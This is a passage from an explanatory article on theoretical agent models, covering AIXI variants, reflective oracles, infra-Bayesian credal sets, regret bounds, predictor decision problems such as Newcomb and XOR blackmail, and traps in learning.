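Ordinary AIXI gives this environment some fixed weight, say one in a thousand, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts never drops below a thousandth, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about sequence prediction to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. No program can generate that sequence, but a person watching would see the pattern at once.

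Normalising joint AIXI's predictions is a small correction that solves much of the problem. Since programs can stop or get stuck, its probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than one. For example, it might give 0.7 to the correct percept and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 unassigned. Dividing by the total of 0.701 raises the correct percept to 0.9986. With this normalisation, the probability of the correct percept tends to one in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. So joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because it assigns too much probability to the history ending, not to the wrong percept.

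Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. The negative result removes a guarantee but doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions, because nobody knows whether its policy would ever produce the harmful ones.

In all these versions of AIXI, nothing that happens in the world can damage or edit the agent's policy. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in 2012. They described several degrees of embedding, and in the most extreme one the agent is only a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. The environment can rewrite those bits like any others, so the agent can't count on carrying out its own plans. Wyeth and Hutter think this formulation captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

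### Agents that predict themselves

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also treat their own actions as data, but they use oracles to keep themselves inside their hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its perceptions. Before acting, the agent predicts what it would perceive after each possible action, counting the action as evidence about which universe it is in. This is evidential reasoning, and it requires the agent to give every action some positive probability, since it can't condition on an action it considers impossible.

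This kind of reasoning lets two agents cooperate without reading each other's code. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical, so each gives prior probability α to the other being an exact copy and 1 − α to the other having an independently drawn policy.

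Let c be an agent's current credence that it faces a copy, and r the probability that an independent opponent cooperates. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperating: 2c + 2(1 − c)r
- defecting: 1 + 2(1 − c)r

The agent therefore cooperates once c is above one half, whatever r is. At first, c equals α. Each round in which the two agents make the same move raises c, because copies always make the same move and independent players often don't.

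Suppose α is 0.2, and half of all policies in the prior defect in the first round, 30% defect in the first two, and 20% in the first three, if the other player does the same:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Policies that would have defected throughout | Credence in a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 20% | 56% | Cooperate |

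The agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if at least 25% of the policies in the prior defect forever, the credence never rises above one half, and the agents never cooperate. The outcome depends on the prior even though each agent has a grain of truth in both cases.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours high values of α. A program for a world with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once, so it may be about half as long as one for a world with two different agents. They also prove that an AIXI-style prior makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, whatever the programming language. This is a good reason to expect some credence in copies, but it doesn't show that the credence will be high enough in a particular game.

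An opponent could exploit these agents by imitating them for three rounds and then defecting. The mismatch would prove that the opponent isn't a copy, so the agents would return to defecting and lose only one round. FairBot can't lose even that round when its guarantee against exploitation holds.

An ordinary Bayesian agent could also learn to cooperate here if it assigned enough probability to the hypothesis that its own move causes the other player's. The learner in repeated Newcomb similarly believes that one-boxing causes the money to appear.

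### Another oracle

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in their theory, but they also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about a single predictor, which averages over all programs that use that oracle, each limited in how often it can do so. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't assign outputs to programs that never produce one. But all the agents must have the same prior and can make only a bounded number of queries per action.

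Because of this bound, the agents can't plan over an infinite future. They look a finite number of steps ahead and use predictions of their own behaviour to estimate what comes after. One might hope that even one step would be enough, because as the agent learned that looking one step ahead always improved on its predicted behaviour, it would come to predict those improvements, and its effective planning horizon would grow.

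Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never approach the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even if it has a grain of truth. Whatever the number of steps, this happens for some programming languages and some computable environments. The result disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that plans one step ahead and predicts its own actions separately from its environment. The agent avoids this failure if, over time, it plans further and further ahead and calculates ever more precisely.

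Even then, the agents converge only to a *subjective* equilibrium. Each one plays a nearly best reply to its beliefs, which are nearly right about what actually happens but can be badly wrong about what would happen if the agent did something else. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition is weak in general environments, where an agent also has to learn its rewards. For any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make them a subjective equilibrium, as with the agent that always presses red.

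The guarantee is stronger in repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves. If all the players also start with the same beliefs about the universe, they come close to an equilibrium in which each policy is nearly a best reply to the others' true policies. Whether a policy is a best reply depends on how we assume the others would behave if that player acted differently. For example, mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium of this kind if we assume that, had one copy defected, the other would have defected too.

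### The price of a shared oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. The 2016 paper proved that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on each correct value. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by answering "no" while the other program runs and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually correct, but nobody can always tell whether a "no" is final.

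This still improves on AIXI, which is limit-computable only if its actions may be slightly suboptimal. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as a promising basis for approximations that improve the longer they run. They see its unbounded computing power as its main limitation, because this leaves open how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. A Gödel machine speeds up its own proof searcher because its time is limited, but an agent with unbounded computing power has no such reason to modify itself.

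The assumption that all players use the same oracle is harder to defend. There are many reflective oracles, which differ in how they treat programs that never stop. If two agents use different oracles, neither agent's class is guaranteed to contain the other agent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify the assumption for all players. They consider it sensible for a single agent that predicts itself, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

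The agents don't know one another's source code, but the oracle partly substitutes for the code that FairBot relies on, because it gives all the agents consistent answers about what each will do. An agent still has to learn which program it is facing, but it can use the oracle to find out what any candidate program would do without running it.

A single learner in an ordinary computable world doesn't need to share its oracle, because the class contains every computable environment whichever reflective oracle it uses. This includes worlds with other agents, as long as those agents run on real computers. The learner has to share its oracle only if the other players are ideal learners of the same kind. A learner that runs on a real computer can't be ideal in this sense, since no computer can average over every computable environment. It has to use a smaller class, which may not contain the world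 it is in.

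## Guarantees when only part of the world is specified

A learner too small to store a complete description of its world may still know parts of it. Suppose it knows that a coin machine shows heads on every even round but knows nothing about the odd rounds. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must still assign probabilities to the odd rounds. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), lets a hypothesis leave those probabilities unspecified.

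An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set. For the coin machine, it contains every probability distribution in which the even rounds come up heads. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. It therefore bets on heads in even rounds and declines to bet in odd ones. An agent can also assign prior probabilities to several such hypotheses. It then finds a policy's worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the prior.

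An infra-Bayesian learner doesn't need a grain of truth in the usual sense, because no hypothesis has to describe the true environment completely. The environment only has to be consistent with one hypothesis, meaning that whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent does next, the true probabilities belong to the set that hypothesis allows.

### A bet against a predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb illustrates the difference with a betting game. The game has two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Omega chooses one question to ask the player, who may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can predict the true answers and the player's bets.

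Bob is a Bayesian, so he has a single probability distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask. He assumes that his bets don't influence the truth. Whichever question he hears, he must think at least one of the two answers has a probability of 50% or more. He therefore expects to gain at least five cents, and he always bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result per round is

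¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475

A different distribution wouldn't help Bob, because Omega would respond to whatever bets he based on it. To avoid the loss, he would have to believe that his bets influence the answers.

Ingrid is infra-Bayesian, and her hypothesis contains every distribution Bob could have chosen. If she bets yes on both questions, her worst-case result is also a loss of $0.475, because in one of these distributions, whenever at least one answer is no, Omega asks a question with that answer. Every other betting plan has a similarly bad distribution, while declining always yields 0, so Ingrid declines.

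This depends on Omega foreseeing her bets. If Ingrid could toss a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she could bet at random and gain five cents a round on average.

Gelb quotes Kosoy's claim that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." Such an agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, and an opponent who can predict the agent may be too complex for any of those hypotheses to describe.

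### Regret against the worst case

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves general guarantees for learners of this kind. In each of T rounds, an agent takes an action, makes an observation and uses both to calculate a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over observations. An adversary who knows everything that has happened so far may pick a different distribution from the set in every round.

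The guarantee compares the agent with the best result that a true hypothesis promises:

regret = T × (the highest worst-case expected reward of any action) − (the agent's expected total reward)

Suppose that, under a hypothesis, one lever pays out 30% to 70% of the time and another 40% to 80%, with a reward of 1 for each payout. The second lever has the better worst case, so always pulling it guarantees an expected reward of at least 400 over 1,000 rounds. If the first lever in fact pays out 70% of the time and the second only 40%, an agent that always pulls the second has no regret relative to that guarantee, even though its expected reward is 300 less than if it had always pulled the first.

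The agent must earn more if its hypothesis class also contains a more precise true hypothesis. Suppose the class includes a second true hypothesis, that the first lever pays at least 65% of the time. An agent with low regret on both hypotheses must then earn nearly 650. In general, an agent with low regret on every true hypothesis in its class must earn close to the highest amount that any of them guarantees.

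Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight because that standard can be unattainable. In some episodic problems, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length.

The true environment must still fall inside one of the agent's sets. A designer can ensure this by adding a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only what the agent would get if everything outside its control went as badly as possible, which is 0 in the lever example. The class then always contains a true hypothesis, so what matters is how much its true hypotheses guarantee.

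### Which problems are learnable?

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps the worst regret over all the hypotheses below a constant times Tᵖ, where T is the number of rounds and p is less than 1. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero as T grows.

Whether a problem is learnable depends mainly on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how far an agent could fall short of what a hypothesis guarantees while its observations barely distinguish that hypothesis from its current beliefs. A small number ε sets how hard the two are to tell apart. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough forecasts, the problem is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem.

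The theory settles whether a problem is learnable more sharply than how fast an agent can learn it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of making forecasts, the bounds for three cases are:

| The coefficient shrinks like | Some algorithm's regret is at most | Every algorithm's regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | (the theorem gives no bound) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
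| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle case, the best achievable regret after 10,000 rounds lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

The algorithm makes its forecasts with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever the outcome. No bettor can profit forever, so the forecasts can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis.

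Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money when the forecasts overestimate the agent's reward. Suppose the agent knows only that a lever pays at least 70% of the time, and it really pays 80%. Without the pessimist, the market could keep forecasting 90%, because that doesn't contradict what the agent knows. The announcement of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that this market closely resembles the one in logical induction.

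For repeated episodes in an environment with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. Over a million episodes, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000, apart from factors for the size of the problem. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

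### A letter about termites

Partial hypotheses can also help with decision problems that involve predictors. In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who can predict the owner, and who knows whether there are termites, may send a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are no termites, and the owner will pay.
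- There are termites, and the owner won't pay.

An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays, because owners who pay after getting it never have termites. But paying only changes which owners get letters, not which houses have termites. An owner who would pay gets a letter whenever the house is free of termites, and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who would refuse.

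A learner that faces this problem repeatedly could make the same mistake. In the rounds when a letter arrives, its records show termites every time it refuses and none when it pays. In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy explained how a learner could avoid this by using incomplete models, the forerunners of infra-Bayesian hypotheses. She considered two:

- Termites come with probability 1% in each round, whatever letters arrive and whatever the agent pays.
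- If the agent pays, there will be no termites.

The first model doesn't specify when letters arrive. It fits the facts if the 1% is the overall rate, since termites are certain in a round when the agent gets a letter and refuses. Under this model, an agent that always refuses loses an average of $10,000 a round, however the letters arrive.

The second model also fits everything the agent observes, but its guarantee is much weaker. It leaves open whether a letter will come, so in the worst case the agent never gets a chance to pay and loses $1,000,000 to termites in every round. A learner with both models must eventually do about as well as the first model guarantees. Paying costs $990 a round more, which is too much to meet that guarantee, so the learner learns to refuse.

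The learner might have a more tempting model, in which letters come in only 1% of rounds and paying prevents the termites. This model predicts an average loss of just $10 for a policy of paying, and it fits the learner's observations as long as the learner refuses to pay. But once the learner adopts a policy of paying, letters arrive in 99% of rounds, and it can reject the model.

### Predictions that the agent can contradict

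Later work on infra-Bayesianism represents a predictor more directly. The hypothesis specifies what happens for each policy that the predictor might foresee, but not which policy it foresees. If the agent contradicts the prediction, that branch is logically impossible and counts as zero loss, so it can never be the worst case.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent takes one box. If the predictor predicted this, the agent gets $1,000,000. If the predictor predicted two-boxing, the agent has contradicted the prediction, so the worst case ignores that branch. The worst case for one-boxing is therefore $1,000,000, and by the same reasoning the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and it also pays in counterfactual mugging.

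When the agent is told the rules of a single game, one can fairly object that the hypothesis already contains the answer, because it rules out false predictions from the start. In a repeated game, the agent may have many other hypotheses, and this one affects its long-run behaviour only through what it guarantees. Even then, a designer must have put a suitable hypothesis in the class.

The method can fail if the agent never gets to contradict a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so always finds it full and gets $1,000,000. In the branch where the predictor wrongly predicts two-boxing, the second box is empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot contradict the prediction. It can then get at most $1,000, by taking both boxes.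 Its worst case is therefore no better than that of an agent that would take both boxes on seeing them full. The infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent between the two policies, although the first earns $1,000,000 and the second only $1,000.

A condition called *pseudocausality* excludes such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal whenever everything that can happen under it is compatible with the agent having followed π*. In the transparent problem, an agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty second box and leaves with $1,000. This is compatible with the agent having followed the optimal policy, which takes both boxes when the second is empty and only the second when it is full. But always taking both boxes isn't optimal, so the problem isn't pseudocausal.

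| Problem | What the predictor does | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Fills the box if it foresees one-boxing | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Sends the letter if exactly one statement is true | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays on heads if the agent would pay on tails | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | Leaves the box empty if it foresees two-boxing on an empty box | Yes |
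| Transparent boxes, full-box version | Fills the box only if it foresees one-boxing on a full box | No |
| Full-box version with noise | Also sometimes fills the box when it foresees two-boxing | Yes |

One theorem covers repeated problems that are pseudocausal. As the agent gives more and more weight to the future, the best worst-case result under the hypothesis approaches the best result in the real problem, and policies that become optimal for the hypothesis also become optimal for the problem.

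Noise helps because it gives the agent a chance to contradict a false prediction. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it foresees two-boxing. An agent that takes one box whenever it sees a full one then has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of going 500 rounds without contradicting that forecast. A long run of false predictions therefore contributes almost nothing to the worst case.

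A defender can reply that no learner should be expected to solve the noiseless version. If an agent expects an empty box and finds a full one, its hypothesis is wrong, and a learner should rely on its other hypotheses. UDT would still take one box, but it starts with the world program and doesn't have to learn the predictor's rule.

### An agent in code

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

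Their first test of worst-case choice used two levers whose payout rates could change every round in an unknown way, within 30–70% for the first and 40–80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which at worst earns 0.3 less per round than the first. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of particular payout rates. Some of these pulled the first lever, which can earn 0.5 less per round than the second. But the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the possible rates would also have pulled the second lever.

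In their version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent has nothing to learn, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, the optimal choice in each case. An evidential decision theorist would also one-box against an accurate predictor, so this test doesn't show an advantage over every rival theory.

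The most informative experiment involved learning. One lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a safe world, that was all. In a risky world, the better lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported results imply that this chance was about 1% and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever was better, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe. The table shows regret relative to someone who knew the true world:

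| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

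In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of about 40, which is what an agent would get by pulling the worse lever in all 100 rounds. It had therefore almost entirely avoided the better lever. The worse lever behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it could never show the agent that the other lever was safe. By Appel and Kosoy's measure, the agent has almost no regret here, because its single set of safe and risky worlds guarantees only the 0.3 that the worse lever yields.

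Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their implementation also handles only small numbers of hypotheses and outcomes.

### Touching the hot stove

The experiment shows how pessimism can reduce an agent's reward, but a worst-case guarantee can also be too weak. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) raises the concern that an agent that has learned that a stove burns its hand may touch it again after unexpected good luck.

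Suppose that each round brings a good or a bad event, which the agent can't influence. The agent loses 1 from each bad event and 0.1 each time it touches the stove. Its only hypothesis about the events is that any sequence is possible, so in the worst case it loses 1 per round even if it never touches the stove. If good and bad events in fact alternate, an agent that touches the stove every round loses only 0.6 per round on average. This is less than the worst-case loss of 1, so a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove every round.

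Ordinary learners have a similar weakness. Suppose that under all of an agent's hypotheses, events are tosses of a biased coin, and the agent's policy is to touch the stove as long as good and bad events alternate. A coin almost never alternates for long, so the policy has low regret under every hypothesis. But if the events actually alternate forever, the agent touches the stove forever.

Partial hypotheses can provide more protection. In an example based on one of Matolcsi's, good events happen in every round whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. All other rounds, about 61%, are bad. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly, but a simple partial hypothesis captures much of it. Under that hypothesis, every round divisible by 4 or 9 is good, and anything may happen in the others. An agent that avoids the stove is then guaranteed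 an average loss of at most 0.667. An agent that always touches it loses about 0.708 on average, so a learner with low regret on this hypothesis can't keep touching it every round.

One might add hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be on average. Matolcsi doubts this would work, because an average must be taken over some period. If each hypothesis specifies a fixed number of rounds, the world may have longer streaks of good and bad luck than any of them allows. If a hypothesis refers to the agent's whole lifetime, testing it may take too long. For example, an agent might have to spend half its life touching a stove to learn whether the stove would then start turning things to gold.

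In the comments, Kosoy replied that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis under which touching it might be beneficial. Scientists playing with chemicals may also have looked foolish before their work led to fertilisers and medicines. This is a good defence of exploration, but Kosoy accepted that the regret bound alone doesn't forbid touching the stove for no reason. She proposed a stricter requirement, then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true even though no single policy is optimal for both.

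Bayesian learners can sometimes exploit partial regularities too. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor that, like AIXI, favours short programs. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, the predictor learns this even when no program can generate the odd-numbered bits. Nobody knows whether it would also learn the right probability if the even-numbered bits were random, with a fixed chance of being 1. The result also covers only prediction, and agents face a further difficulty because their actions may affect what happens later.

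### Traps, passwords and computing time

A *trap* is an action with consequences that the agent can never undo. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to the highest possible reward forever and the right door leads to no reward, while in another world the doors are reversed. An agent that can't tell which world it is in will do badly in at least one of them, whatever policy it follows. Partial hypotheses don't help, because each of these worlds is also an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, with a single distribution in its set.

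Appel and Kosoy's theorems avoid traps because each hypothesis assigns an action the same set of distributions in every round, regardless of what happened before. An adversary can respond to the agent's mistakes, but only by choosing distributions from that set, so the guaranteed reward remains available. The assumption would fail for a robot that broke by falling down the stairs in one episode and stayed broken in the next.

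Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) treats traps and incomplete hypotheses as separate problems. Traps are especially common when other agents are involved, because those agents remember what one has done. Traps also make planning harder, since finding a nearly optimal Bayesian policy is then NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. No known algorithm can do this quickly in every case.

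Even without traps, an agent can be slow to learn a world that has a short description. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only when the agent enters the correct 20-digit binary password, and a wrong attempt just returns the agent to the start. The password takes only 20 bits to describe, but the agent may have to try nearly all 1,048,576 possibilities.

Infra-Bayesian agents have better guarantees when they consider more hypotheses. Matolcsi leaves open which class of hypotheses would be detailed enough to give good guarantees and still fit in an agent smaller than its world, and doubts that theory can settle the question. Kosoy is more optimistic and argues that deep learning's success across many fields suggests that a rich but manageable prior exists. That success is evidence that machines can learn a great deal in practice, but it doesn't provide the prior or a regret bound for it.

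To deal with traps, Kosoy suggests agents that learn about computations by running programs, since most programs can run without doing permanent harm. An agent could use what it learned to plan better in the outside world, where mistakes may be irreversible. Another of her proposals starts with a policy people already know is safe. Both proposals require someone to identify some safe actions in advance, because the agent can't safely find them by trial and error.
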